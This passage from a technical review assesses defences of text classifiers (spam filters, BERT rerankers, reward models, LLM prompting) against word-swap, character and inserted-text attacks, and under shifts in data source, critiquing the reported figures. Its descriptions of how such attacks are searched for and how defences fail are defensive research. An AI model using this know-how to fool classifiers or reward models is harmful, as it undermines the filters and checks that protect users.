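The three-filter combination catches 8.9 points more look-alike spam than its BERT member alone, but more than a third of the messages it flags are legitimate. Nearly all of its false alarms probably come from the LSTM, which wrongly flags 2.90% of legitimate messages by itself. Adding a filter under this rule cannot reduce the spam caught or the false alarms, so some improvement on spam is almost guaranteed. A fairer comparison, which Salman and colleagues do not report, would lower the partly trained BERT's threshold until it flagged 2.94% of legitimate messages, as the combination does.

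For bank alerts and login codes, they recommend blocking a message only when a majority or all of the filters flag it, so that fewer legitimate messages are blocked. With the same three filters, a majority vote caught only 48.6% of look-alike spam. An operator who knows about look-alike characters would do better to train on them or convert them to ordinary letters before classification.

### Swapped words and inserted text

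Tests with fixed edits don't show whether protection carries over when a program searches for the most damaging change. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tests this on retrievers, which find passages that match a search query; rerankers, which sort the passages found; and reward models, which rate a language model's answers. An attacker edits an irrelevant passage or a poor answer until it outscores a relevant passage or a good answer.

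The training adds a penalty whenever an altered text scores higher than the original. If s(x) is the model's score for a text x and x′ is the altered version, the training loss is

L = L₀ + w × max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²,

where L₀ is the ordinary loss and w sets the strength of the training. The altered versions come from simple edits to letters and words, from word swaps guided by gradients, or from inserted content. The test also includes swaps suggested by a masked language model, which none of the training methods used. At each step the attack tries 256 altered texts, and it can take up to 512 steps.

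The table shows the results for rerankers. The middle columns give the average number of steps an attack needed, counting a failed attack as 512 steps, so higher is better. The last column gives the share of inserted, unrelated sentences that raised a passage's score, so lower is better.

| Training | Letter and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
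| None | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% |
| Letter and word edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% |
| PGD on word vectors | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% |
| Inserted content | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.2% |
| All four | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3% |

Training on letter and word edits delayed gradient-guided swaps by 44 steps, or 38% of the delay from training on those swaps directly. Training on the swaps produced 54% of the delay against letter and word edits that training on those edits did. Protection therefore carried over only partly between the two kinds of local edit. Against inserted sentences, both kinds of training made the reranker slightly worse, likely because a model can learn to ignore small changes inside a sentence without learning not to rank a passage higher when irrelevant text is added.

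The pattern varies with the model's task. Training on inserted content made rerankers slightly easier to attack with edits and swaps, but it made reward models harder to attack, raising the number of steps needed for letter and word edits from 98 to 163. PGD training slightly reduced the success rate of sentence injections against retrievers, from 31.2% to 28.2%. In reward models, stronger PGD training was associated with lower robustness to injections, but only very weakly.

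Even after training, language-model swaps eventually succeeded against more than 90% of texts for every model and method. The defences mostly make attacks take longer. When the search was limited to 128 steps, training on letter and word edits appeared to reduce the attack success rate against a retriever much more than it did with the full search. A held-out test with a small search budget can therefore make a delay look like lasting protection.

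The fully trained model is not always the best reference. The reranker trained only on gradient-guided swaps resisted them for 178 steps, compared with 151 for the one trained on every kind of attack. When combined training reduces the gain against one kind of attack, measuring a partly trained model's gain as a share of that reduced gain makes the partly trained model look better than it is.

### Treating attacked texts as a separate domain

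A defence can also be designed to learn what different attacks have in common. In *SemRoDe*, Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) observe that attacked texts form their own clusters in the vectors a classifier computes just before its final answer. They treat these texts as a separate domain, as if they came from another source, and train the model to bring this domain and that of unattacked texts together.

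The method first attacks 10% of the training texts and stores the results. During training, it compares batches of clean and attacked texts and adds the distance between them to the ordinary loss:

L = L₀ + λD, with D = ‖average of φ(h) − average of φ(h′)‖².

Here h and h′ are the vectors of clean and attacked texts, and λ sets the weight of the distance between them. The function φ maps the vectors into a space where two groups have the same average only if their whole distributions match. This distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy.

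The distance does not account for labels, a weakness that Formento and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose half the texts are positive, and an attack swaps the positions of the positive and negative texts. The overall distribution would not change, so D would be zero, but the classifier would get every text wrong. Real attacks move texts less neatly, but a small distance still does not guarantee correct answers.

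To test how well the protection carries over to other attacks, the team trained on one attack at a time and tested on four. The table gives BERT's accuracy (%) under attack on the MR film reviews.

| Training | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 21.2 | 32.6 | 13.8 | 5.8 |
| A2T | 18.0 | 32.6 | 13.8 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary adversarial training on TextFooler | 25.8 | 34.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
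| SemRoDe on PWWS | 37.0 | 45.8 | 38.2 | 28.2 |
| SemRoDe on BERT-Attack | 38.2 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 29.4 |
| SemRoDe on TextFooler | 37.8 | 44.6 | 39.0 | 28.6 |
| SemRoDe on TextBugger | 37.4 | 47.6 | 39.4 | 28.8 |

The choice of training attack makes little difference to SemRoDe. A model trained on PWWS gains 24.4 points against TextFooler, 97% of the 25.2 points gained by training on TextFooler itself. Shared vocabulary cannot explain this. For a typical word, the sources that PWWS and TextFooler draw on have only 1.6% of their combined replacements in common, and no two of the four sources overlap by more than 10.4%.

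The team ran each experiment once, on 500 texts. On AG News, BERT trained with SemRoDe on PWWS kept only 45.0% accuracy under PWWS, while the undefended model kept 56.2%. Training on any of the other three attacks raised BERT's accuracy under PWWS to at least 75%. RoBERTa trained on PWWS showed no such drop, so the BERT result may have come from a single failed run, but only repeated training could confirm that.

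In these tests, the four attacks also share a search modelled on TextFooler's, with the same similarity threshold and up to 50 candidates per word. When Formento and colleagues changed the search, SemRoDe's protection shrank. Its gain was 25.2 points under TextFooler's usual search, 17.2 points under a greedy search that does not fix the order of the words in advance, and 12.6 points under beam search, which develops several altered versions of the text at once.

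The SemRoDe paper describes these tests as adaptive, but changing the attack's search method doesn't target the alignment itself. An attack designed for SemRoDe might look for word swaps that move a text into the middle of the other class's clean cluster, where the distance wouldn't reveal the attack.

### What predicts transfer

SemRoDe's results, like A2T's, suggest that a shared source of synonyms is a poor predictor of whether robustness to one attack carries over to another. The part of the text that an attack changes seems to matter more. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained BERT on SST-2 against either single-character edits or word swaps, then attacked it with both. The table shows attack success rates.

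| Training | Clean accuracy | One-character edits | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| Character edits | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| Word swaps | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Training on character edits did not make word swaps less successful, and training on word swaps made character edits slightly more successful. This conflicts with the SMS study, where training on inserted letters and zero-width characters also helped against replaced words. The SMS filter may have been treating any alteration as a sign of spam, which doesn't work when the training set contains altered texts of both classes, as it did for SST-2. The SST-2 attacks also searched for damaging changes, so they were a harder test of transfer.

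SemRoDe's results also partly conflict with the table. Ordinary adversarial training on TextFooler lowered accuracy under character insertions from 48.0% to 45.8%, consistent with Abad Rocamora and colleagues' findings. Training with SemRoDe on the same attack raised accuracy to 58.8%. How a model learns from the attacked texts may therefore matter as much as which attack produced them.

A small change in an attack's rules can defeat a defence, even when the attack stays within the same family. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested an encoding that treats similarly spelt words as the same word. Attackers succeeded only 0.96% of the time when they had to follow five rules, such as leaving the first and last letters unchanged. Removing only the rule that limited edits to lowercase English letters raised the success rate to 98.09%. Sorting attacks into "character edits" and "word swaps" would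 have put both versions in the same category.

Model size may help too. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters against attacks that add a string of characters or word fragments to the end of a text. After adversarial training, protection often transferred to a new threat model better in larger models than in smaller ones. Without such training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On a spam task, one attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

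Most of the experiments on word swaps used BERT or RoBERTa, so they may underestimate transfer in larger models. Testers can't count on better transfer, though, and should hold out at least one attack that changes a different part of the text than the training attacks do, and one that uses a different search method. They should report results separately for each attack, because an average over nine kinds of edit would have hidden most of the SMS filter's weakness against look-alike letters.

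## Measuring accuracy on data from a new source

Most texts that reach a review classifier are written by people who aren't trying to fool it, and many differ from its training data. If a defence makes the classifier less accurate on those texts, it can cause more errors than it prevents. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), training on worst-case changes smooths a model's decision boundaries, which should also make it less sensitive to a change of source. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020), however, cites earlier work in which adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary data. The effect seems to depend mostly on the kind of training.

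### Kinds of shift

In their survey, Li and colleagues divide natural shifts into changes of genre, such as from film reviews to tweets, and changes of sub-population within a genre, such as from American to Chinese restaurants. Either can alter background features, which are equally common in every class, or semantic features, which bear on the label. Writing style is usually a background feature. Problems arise when a background feature happens to predict the label in the training data. For example, a classifier trained on film reviews may learn to associate a certain director's name with bad reviews, which doesn't help it classify restaurant reviews.

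When the data source changes, the right answer for the same input sometimes changes too. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) separates covariate shift, where the inputs change, from concept shift, where the relation between inputs and answers changes. For example, "unpredictable" is praise for a film's plot but a complaint about a car's brakes. Making a film-review classifier stable under word swaps would not teach it the second meaning.

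Text from a single source also changes over time. To measure the effect, a tester trains a model on texts up to a certain date, then tests it on later texts and, as a control, on held-back texts from the earlier period. The SMS filter that caught nearly all of a newer collection of fraudulent messages had no defence, and none of the defence studies described so far compared defended and undefended models on later text. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that time is the only shift a tester can be sure of for large language models, because they may have been trained on any older public dataset.

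Some test sets are hard by design. In HANS, for example, the sentences in each pair share most of their words, but the second often doesn't follow from the first. Models that treat shared words as proof of entailment get those pairs wrong. Such a set shows whether a model relies on a particular shortcut, but not how often that shortcut would cause errors on ordinary text from a new source, so its results belong in a separate column.

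### Choosing a training and test pair

Many popular pairs of training and test sets are too easy to be very informative. Gupta and colleagues collected the sets used in 177 papers from 2020 to 2022, kept 101 pairs, and fine-tuned their 19 models three times on each training set. In 14 pairs, at least one model scored above 90% on test data from its training source and lost no more than 3 points on data from the new source.

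Models still failed on other dataset pairs, including almost all those for checking claims against evidence and for recognising paraphrases. In reading comprehension, no model both scored above 90 on data from its training source and stayed close to that score on new data. Some test sets designed to be difficult were harder still. Among models with at least 85% accuracy on data from their training source, the best reached only 50.9% on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings. The best model reached 94.5% on a set of film reviews that people had minimally rewritten to reverse the verdict.

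None of the 19 models had a defence, so these results identify hard pairs but don't show whether a defence helps. An easy pair can still be used to check whether a defence lowers accuracy, but it leaves almost no room for improvement.

Yuan and colleagues propose a method for pairing training and test sets, which they used to build the BOSS benchmark. They look for a large and varied training set. To choose the test sets, they average the sentence vectors of each dataset, compare the averages, and discard candidates too similar to the training set. From each remaining source, they prefer the dataset on which a trained model loses the most accuracy. The table shows their results for a model trained to classify Amazon product reviews as positive, negative or neutral.

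| Test data | Similarity to Amazon (out of 100) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100 | 90.9% |
| DSC (product reviews, no neutral class) | 86.0 | 95.6% |
| DynaSent (sentences chosen or written to be hard) | 57.3 | 47.4% |
| Yelp | 49.2 | 89.3% |
| IMDB (no neutral class) | 36.7 | 92.7% |
| SST (short film reviews) | 33.7 | 75.2% |
| SemEval (tweets) | 24.7 | 49.9% |

Similarity between datasets is a poor guide to difficulty. DynaSent is closer to Amazon than Yelp is, yet the model scores 42 points lower on it. The scores on DSC and IMDB are inflated because those sets lack the neutral class, which is often the hardest to recognise. A tester should therefore measure the drop in accuracy directly, on test sets with the same classes.

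Choosing datasets by the size of the accuracy drop favours those whose annotators drew the line between neutral and positive differently, and no defence can fix that. Having people relabel a small sample under the original instructions would show how much of the drop comes from this disagreement. Choosing this way also favours datasets on which the model used to measure the drop scored low by chance. If that model is then used as the undefended baseline, the defended model will look slightly better than it is, so a separate model should be used to choose the datasets.

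### What to compare

The effect of a defence on new data is the defended model's accuracy on that data minus the undefended model's. Comparing how much accuracy each model loses between the old source and the new one can favour a worse model. In BOSS, an ensemble meant to avoid dataset biases lost only 9 points between Amazon and DynaSent, while an ordinarily trained model lost 44. The ensemble was less accurate on both datasets, and its loss was smaller because it scored just 50.7% on Amazon, against 90.9% for the ordinarily trained model.

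Even a real gain on new data may have little to do with robustness. Models that are better at home are usually better elsewhere too. A tester can fit a line through the scores of several undefended models and ask how far the defended one lies above it:

extra accuracy = A_new − (a + b × A_home).

If b is 0.8 and a defence raises accuracy on data from the original source by one point, 0.8 points of its gain on new data are what any model with the same original-source accuracy would show. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) compared many models in this way and found that those with robustness interventions followed the same trend as those without.

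The relation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on data from a new source isn't always a straight line. Yuan and colleagues found that on entailment tasks, accuracy on new data first fell and then rose as accuracy on the original data rose. On AdvCivil, a set of online comments that they had altered with automatic attacks, models with higher accuracy on the original data did worse throughout.

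### Training on attacked texts

Yoo and Qi tested their A2T models on data from new sources, without an attack. The table gives accuracy averaged over three training runs. A2T-MLM is the version in which BERT chooses the replacement words.

| Training → test data | Classifier | Undefended | A2T | A2T-MLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB → Yelp | BERT | 92.13% | 92.50% | 90.67% |
| IMDB → Yelp | RoBERTa | 94.09% | 94.41% | 94.48% |
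| MR → Yelp | BERT | 90.60% | 88.45% | 85.32% |
| MR → Yelp | RoBERTa | 93.42% | 93.45% | 92.93% |
| Yelp → IMDB | BERT | 88.31% | 89.24% | 85.01% |
| Yelp → IMDB | RoBERTa | 91.94% | 91.86% | 90.44% |
| SNLI → MNLI | BERT | 73.34% | 73.79% | 70.93% |
| SNLI → MNLI | RoBERTa | 77.66% | 77.88% | 74.82% |

A2T improved accuracy in six of the eight cases, and Yoo and Qi conclude that it can help a model generalise. But each improvement was below one point, and BERT lost 2.15 points from MR to Yelp, so the average change was 0.01 points. A2T-MLM lowered accuracy in seven cases, and the average loss over all eight was 2.1 points.

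Half of these tests barely involve a shift. IMDB to Yelp is an easy pair by the standard of Gupta and colleagues, since both undefended models score above 90% on IMDB and lose less than 2 points on Yelp. The models trained on MR do better on Yelp than on MR. On the two harder pairs, A2T's average gain is 0.4 points, which is encouraging but could be due to chance.

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with BERT and got worse results for A2T. They also tried back-translation and two methods that perturb word vectors (PGD training and LDS). LDS penalises the model when a small perturbation changes its prediction, regardless of the correct label. The last two columns show how often TextFooler succeeded on data from the training source.

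| Training | IMDB → Yelp | MR → Yelp | TextFooler, IMDB | TextFooler, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 91.24% | 87.06% | 80.6% | 82.1% |
| A2T | 89.97% | 83.62% | 86.5% | 77.9% |
| A2T-MLM | 89.15% | 81.79% | 65.3% | 79.7% |
| BERT-Attack texts | 90.04% | 80.41% | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Back-translation | 91.50% | 87.77% | 45.9% | 72.8% |
| LDS | 92.09% | 81.80% | 91.5% | 88.6% |
| PGD | 92.11% | 88.16% | 94.7% | 87.8% |

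All three methods that train on attacked texts lowered accuracy on Yelp. When models were trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp, A2T lowered accuracy by 1.3 points in this study but raised it by 0.4 in the original study. In both studies, A2T lowered accuracy when BERT was trained on MR, and A2T-MLM lowered it more.

### Why attacked texts help or hurt

Yoo and Qi attribute A2T's gains to regularisation, meaning that the altered texts keep the model from relying on the exact wording of its training data. Regularisation usually helps most when training data are scarce, yet the clearest losses came on MR, which has only 8,500 training texts, while BERT gained on the three larger sets. Variety alone doesn't explain the gains either, because back-translation supplied about as many new texts as A2T in the same experiments, and accuracy on data from a new source fell by 0.3 points on average.

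For A2T-MLM, they blame the wrong labels that result when BERT's replacements change a text's meaning. If so, accuracy should also fall on data from the training source, and most of all on entailment, where one word can change the answer. The method did lower accuracy on that data in all eight cases, and the largest falls, of 2.4 and 3.0 points, were on SNLI, an entailment dataset. Altinisik and colleagues give much the same explanation for the losses in their study.

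This can't fully explain the losses, though, because LDS replaces no words and so can't produce a text with the wrong meaning, yet it lost 5.3 points from MR to Yelp while gaining 1.2 on MR itself. A model trained on a few thousand single sentences may become stable in ways that suit only single sentences, or this may have been one bad training run. Neither study ran a direct test, which would be to replace the attacked texts whose labels had changed with valid ones and train again.

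### Perturbing word vectors

PGD improved accuracy on Yelp for models trained on either dataset in the table, but it also made TextFooler's attacks succeed more often. It did reduce the success rate of A2T's milder attack, from 59.5% to 43.0% on IMDB. Altinisik and colleagues limited the perturbations to a length of 0.003, which is smaller than the 0.01 at which PGD offered almost no protection in the 2021 benchmark. With perturbations that small, PGD is better described as a way to improve ordinary accuracy than as a defence.

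The same caution applies to the largest recorded gains. *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding* (Pereira, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a method, TAT, that keeps a running count of the wrong answers a model gives for each correct label. For each training text, TAT picks a wrong label with probability proportional to its count, shifts the text's word vectors slightly towards that label, and penalises the model if its prediction changes. Training therefore concentrates on the model's most common confusions. The researchers trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on four other entailment datasets.

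| Training | SNLI (image captions) | SciTail (science questions) | MedNLI (medical records) | HANS (hard by design) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.1% | 77.3% | 43.2% | 55.4% |
| FreeLB | 80.5% | 78.6% | 56.8% | 62.0% |
| TAT | 81.0% | 78.8% | 60.6% | 65.8% |

On SNLI and SciTail, TAT's gains of 0.9 and 1.5 points are no larger than its gain of 1.7 points on test data from the training source. Its gains of 17.4 points on MedNLI and 10.4 points on HANS are too large to be explained by that improvement. They may be partly due to how badly ordinary training did on those two datasets. Pereira and colleagues limited each coordinate of the perturbation to 0.00001 and ran no word-substitution attack, so there is no evidence that TAT protects against one.

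FreeLB's gains were more modest in BOSS, where Yuan and colleagues tested five methods on 15 new datasets. FreeLB beat ordinary training on nine of them, more than any other method, but the next best did so on eight. Across the nine classification datasets, its average gain was 0.9 points, or 0.2 without AdvCivil, which consists of attacked comments. Label smoothing, which also offers some protection against word swaps, improved accuracy on four of these nine datasets but lowered it slightly on average. Small differences here mean little, because the paper describes the defended sentiment models as T5-base but reports the same scores for the undefended model as for T5-large.

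The methods that most reliably improve accuracy on new data are therefore the ones with the least evidence of protection against an attacker. Back-translation may be an exception. It was the most effective method against TextFooler in the comparison by Altinisik and colleagues, and accuracy on Yelp rose slightly. But in Yoo and Qi's tests, it lowered BERT's accuracy on the same two pairs.

### Large language models

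Changing the model can affect accuracy far more than defending it. In BOSS, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 77.2% on DynaSent with a few Amazon examples in its prompt, almost 30 points above the fine-tuned T5. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that its training data may have included some of the test data.

Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested whether a method designed to resist attacks also helps on data from new sources, and vice versa. They used two prompting methods that need no training. The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), designed to resist attacks, has the model look for suspicious words, clean up the text, answer, and check the answer. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) introduced in-context rewriting (ICR) for data from new sources. ICR has a language model rewrite each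 input in the style of familiar examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent with neither method, with AHP and with ICR.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptRobust (attacked) | 70.7 / 61.5 / 70.3 | 77.4 / 58.3 / 80.9 | 80.2 / 85.5 / 69.2 |
| AdvGLUE++ (attacked) | 44.1 / 45.3 / 51.7 | 50.0 / 42.8 / 48.8 | 49.6 / 48.4 / 55.4 |
| Flipkart (product reviews) | 71.3 / 77.3 / 67.3 | 75.7 / 80.5 / 75.2 | 80.7 / 84.7 / 85.0 |
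| DDXPlus (medical diagnosis) | 14.0 / 13.5 / 16.0 | 21.0 / 19.5 / 16.0 | 37.0 / 43.6 / 41.0 |

(For ICR with the smallest model on DDXPlus, the paper prints an accuracy of 60.0%. Its recall figure of 16.0% is almost certainly the right one, since the two nearly always match elsewhere in those results.)

Yang and colleagues conclude that transfer between the two kinds of robustness is limited, but the figures suggest that neither method reliably improved even the kind it was designed for. AHP helped in only two of six tests with attacked text but in four of six with text from new sources. ICR helped in three of six tests of each kind.

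They also report that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated in the smallest model, negatively related in the middle one and positively related in Mixtral. The data give weak support for this. They scaled each benchmark so that the worst method scored 0 and the best 1, which makes a two-point gap count as much as a twenty-point gap, and then fitted a line to the results of three or four methods. The samples were also small, with 300 reviews and 100 medical cases. At 40% accuracy on 100 cases, the margin of error is nearly 10 points either way. They also had to assume, without confirmation, that the reviews and medical cases were new to the models.

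No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this comparison on a larger scale, but two from 2026 are relevant. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) trains a detector of machine-written text on examples rewritten to look human. On a dataset not used in training, the detector was about 87% accurate. The accuracy of RADAR, another adversarially trained detector, fell to 35.4% on the same dataset, and it gave nearly the same answer for every text, so adversarial training alone evidently does not guarantee accuracy on new data.

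*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang et al., 2026) applied FreeLB to Llama 3 8B and tested it on two question sets from 2025, after the model's release. Without an attack, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 62.5% on aerospace engineering and from 45.0% to 48.0% on climate science. The aerospace set has only 80 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 11 points. The climate set has 2,364, so its 3-point gain is more trustworthy. However, the undefended model may simply have been trained less well, because FreeLB also raised accuracy on one task with data from the training source from 52.6% to 82.1%, far more than adversarial training usually adds.

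Their own hybrid defence, which may refuse to answer, scored 91.4% on the climate questions. That figure covers only the questions it answered, and the paper leaves the refusal rate blank. The share of all questions answered correctly is

accuracy on answered questions × (1 − refusal rate).

If the defence refused half of them, it would answer 45.7% of all questions correctly, about the same as the undefended model.

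## Attacking the defended model on data from a new source

A defence can score well on unattacked new data and on familiar data under attack, yet give little protection when the new data is attacked. Label smoothing, a training method that softens the target labels, is an example. Yang and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 film reviews and tested it on Yelp business reviews. It classified 92.4% of the unattacked Yelp reviews correctly with smoothing and 92.5% without, so the defence seemed to do no harm. But under the TextFooler attack, the gain from smoothing fell from 6.9 points on SST-2 to 1.2 points on Yelp.

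Retraining a model for new data can also make it easier to attack, even when its accuracy improves. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that this often happened with undefended language models. On a hate-speech collection, GPT-2's accuracy rose by 3.67% while the attack success rate rose by 20.4% on average.

### Which models to train and attack

Call the original source A and the new one B. The test has three steps:

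1. Train a defended and an undefended model on A. Train a second pair on B, with the same settings and, if possible, the same number of texts.
2. Attack all four models on one random sample of texts from B, and check that the successful attacks preserve the label.
3. Attack the two models trained on A on texts from A as well.

Write G(A→B) for the robustness gain of models trained on A and attacked on B. The tester can then calculate two shares:

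G(A→B)/G(A→A) and G(A→B)/G(B→B).

The first compares the defended model's gain on new data with its gain on data from its original source. The second compares it with what the defence achieves on B when trained on B. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) makes a similar distinction for unattacked accuracy, in a study of over 14,000 shifts. A large drop from a model's score on its original source often meant only that the new data were harder. Comparison with a model trained on the new source reveals this, because that model faces the same difficulty.

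One difficulty with attacking a model on data from a new source is that the texts may differ in length. SST-2 sentences average 17 words and Yelp reviews average 133, so an attacker has many more words to change in a Yelp review.

### How label smoothing works

In ordinary training, the target is 1 for the right class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing takes a share α of that weight and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

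y′ₖ = (1 − α)yₖ + α/K.

With two classes and α = 0.45, label smoothing sets the targets to 0.775 for the right class and 0.225 for the wrong one. An adversarial variant assigns all of α to the class with the lowest predicted probability. This made little difference on AG News, where TextFooler succeeded 77.7% of the time against the variant and 77.5% against ordinary label smoothing.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, work out what this does to a classifier's raw scores. Let M be the amount by which the right class's score exceeds the wrong one's. With two classes, their formula for the loss becomes

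L = (α/2)M + ln(1 + e^(−M)).

The second term is the ordinary loss, which keeps falling as M grows. The first term rises with M, so the total has a minimum, at

M = ln(2/α − 1).

For α = 0.45 that is about 1.24. Training therefore stops pushing the scores apart once the model is moderately confident.

A smaller gap does not by itself protect a model. Suppose an undefended model has a gap of 4.8 on some review and each well-chosen swap reduces it by 1.3. Four swaps then flip the answer. If smoothing shrinks the gap to 1.24 and the effect of each swap to 0.33, an attacker still needs four. The model becomes more robust only if the effect of a swap shrinks proportionally more than the gap does, say to 0.2, in which case the attacker needs seven. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) argues that smoothing helps in this way by making the scores less sensitive to changes in the input,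 at least against gradient-based attacks.

### From film reviews to business reviews

Yang and colleagues trained BERT and the smaller DistilBERT with α = 0 and α = 0.45. They attacked the models on up to 1,000 test texts from each collection, using TextFooler, BAE and the white-box SemAttack, which searches for small changes in the word vectors that flip the answer and correspond to real words. They also attacked BERT with another gradient-based method, which learns a probability distribution over altered texts and samples from it.

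SemAttack gives the most striking result. With BERT trained on Yelp, its success rate on Yelp was 93.55% without smoothing and 36.17% with it. Accuracy under attack was therefore

97.73% × (1 − 0.9355) = 6.3% without smoothing, and
97.70% × (1 − 0.3617) = 62.4% with it,

a gain of 56.1 points. With BERT trained on SST-2, the same calculation gives 3.9% and 29.4% on Yelp, a gain of 25.5 points. That is 46% of the gain from training on Yelp. It is also 86% of the 29.8 points that the SST-2 model gained at home.

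The table gives BERT's gains in points for all four attacks, with the training source before the arrow and the test source after it.

| Attack | SST-2 → SST-2 | Yelp → Yelp | SST-2 → Yelp | Share of the gain at home | Share of the Yelp-trained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAttack | 29.8 | 56.1 | 25.5 | 86% | 46% |
| Gradient-based sampling | 14.2 | 12.3 | 4.5 | 31% | 36% |
| BAE | 3.4 | 10.0 | 2.7 | 79% | 27% |
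| TextFooler | 6.9 | 6.3 | 1.2 | 17% | 19% |

Under every attack, smoothing helped the model trained on SST-2 less on Yelp than on SST-2, and less than it helped a model trained on Yelp. Its benefit on Yelp can be expressed as a share of either of those larger benefits. The two shares are nearly equal for TextFooler and the sampling attack but far apart for SemAttack and BAE, because under those two attacks smoothing helped the Yelp-trained model on Yelp much more than it helped the SST-2 model on SST-2. The first share is needed to decide whether to keep an existing filter, and the second is more useful for deciding whether to pay for new training data.

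However, the second share may exaggerate the effect of the shift, because Yelp has 560,000 training texts and SST-2 has only 67,000. DistilBERT's results are less consistent than BERT's. Under SemAttack, its gain fell from 19.7 points in-domain to 15.4 on Yelp, but under BAE it rose from 2.5 to 4.6.

The share for BERT under TextFooler is based on very few texts. Of 1,000 attacked Yelp reviews, the undefended model trained on SST-2 classified 4 correctly and the smoothed one 16. When an attack succeeds on nearly every text, the tester should also record how many words it had to change, because accuracies so close to zero can't differ much.

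### Two transfers that are harder to read

Yang and colleagues also trained on MR and tested on SST-2. Smoothing lowered TextFooler's success rate on SST-2 by 7.5 points when BERT was trained on SST-2, but did not lower it when BERT was trained on MR. With or without smoothing, the MR-trained model classified 72 of the 872 sentences correctly under attack. This model had little protection to lose, however, because smoothing barely helped it on MR itself. There, smoothing lowered TextFooler's success rate only from 92.5% to 92.0% and raised accuracy under attack by 0.4 points.

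DistilBERT under SemAttack shows the same pattern more clearly. Smoothing added 2.0 points when the model was trained and tested on MR, 2.2 points when it was trained on MR and tested on SST-2, and 19.7 points when it was trained on SST-2. The small gain from training on MR therefore carried over to SST-2, but the size of the gain depended on the training set, perhaps because MR is so small.

Going from MR to SST-2 is hardly a distribution shift. SST-2's sentences come from the same collection as MR's, so many of the SST-2 test sentences were probably in MR's training set. That would help explain why the MR-trained BERT scored 90.7% on SST-2 but only 84.4% on MR's own test set.

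The third transfer, from SNLI to the more varied MNLI, appears to be an exception. Smoothing reduced TextFooler's success rate by 0.35 points on SNLI and 2.0 points on MNLI, and BAE's by 0.1 points on SNLI and 1.8 points on MNLI. Against SemAttack, however, smoothing helped less on MNLI, where it raised accuracy under attack by 0.7 points, compared with 6.4 points on SNLI.

This exception is too weak to support a theory. Under TextFooler, the undefended model still classified 38 of 1,000 MNLI pairs correctly, and the smoothed model 52. That difference of 14 pairs is within the margin of error, which is about 18 for two independent samples but would be narrower if both models were attacked on the same pairs. The result also depends on the amount of smoothing. With α = 0.1, TextFooler's success rate on MNLI did not fall, while BAE's fell by 5.4 points.

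Smoothing lowered clean accuracy on MNLI too, by 1.3 points for BERT and 3.3 for DistilBERT. BERT's loss is about as large as its 1.4-point gain under TextFooler, so an operator would benefit only if most of the incoming texts were attacks. Yang and colleagues did not train a model on MNLI, so we can't tell how much smoothing could have achieved there. They average their results on familiar data over three runs but don't say whether they did the same for the new data.

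### Why the gains shrink

One likely reason is that models are less confident on unfamiliar text. In the example above, an attacker needed four swaps against the undefended model and seven against the smoothed one. If unfamiliar wording halves both gaps, to 2.4 and 0.62, and each swap has the same effect as before, the attacker needs two swaps for the undefended model and four for the smoothed one. The smoothed model's advantage shrinks from three swaps to two, even though smoothing works as well as before.

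Yang and colleagues have some evidence that bears on this. They sorted Yelp reviews by the model's confidence, for models trained on Yelp and on SST-2, and found that smoothing reduced BAE's success mainly on the texts with high confidence. If a shift leaves fewer such texts, the average gain should fall. They did not test whether this accounts for the loss, but the calculation is simple. If w_b is the share of texts in confidence band b and s_b is the attack's success rate in that band, the overall success rate is

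w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

A tester can take the attack success rate at each confidence level on the original data and weight it by the share of new texts at that level. If the result matches the success rate measured on the new data, lower confidence is enough to explain the change. If the measured rate is higher, the model is easier to attack on the new data even at the same confidence level.

Longer texts can explain part of the loss between SST-2 and Yelp, but not the gap between the two models on Yelp, since both were tested on reviews of the same length. A direct test would be to cut the Yelp reviews to single sentences, have people relabel them, and repeat the attack.

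Unfamiliar vocabulary is the least examined explanation. A model trained on film reviews is unlikely to learn to treat "overpriced" and "costly" alike, so swapping such words may change its scores as much as it would without smoothing. Sorting the successful swaps by how often the original word appeared in the training data would show whether rare words account for more of the successes on Yelp. Yang and colleagues do not report this analysis.

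### Whether smoothing misled the attacks

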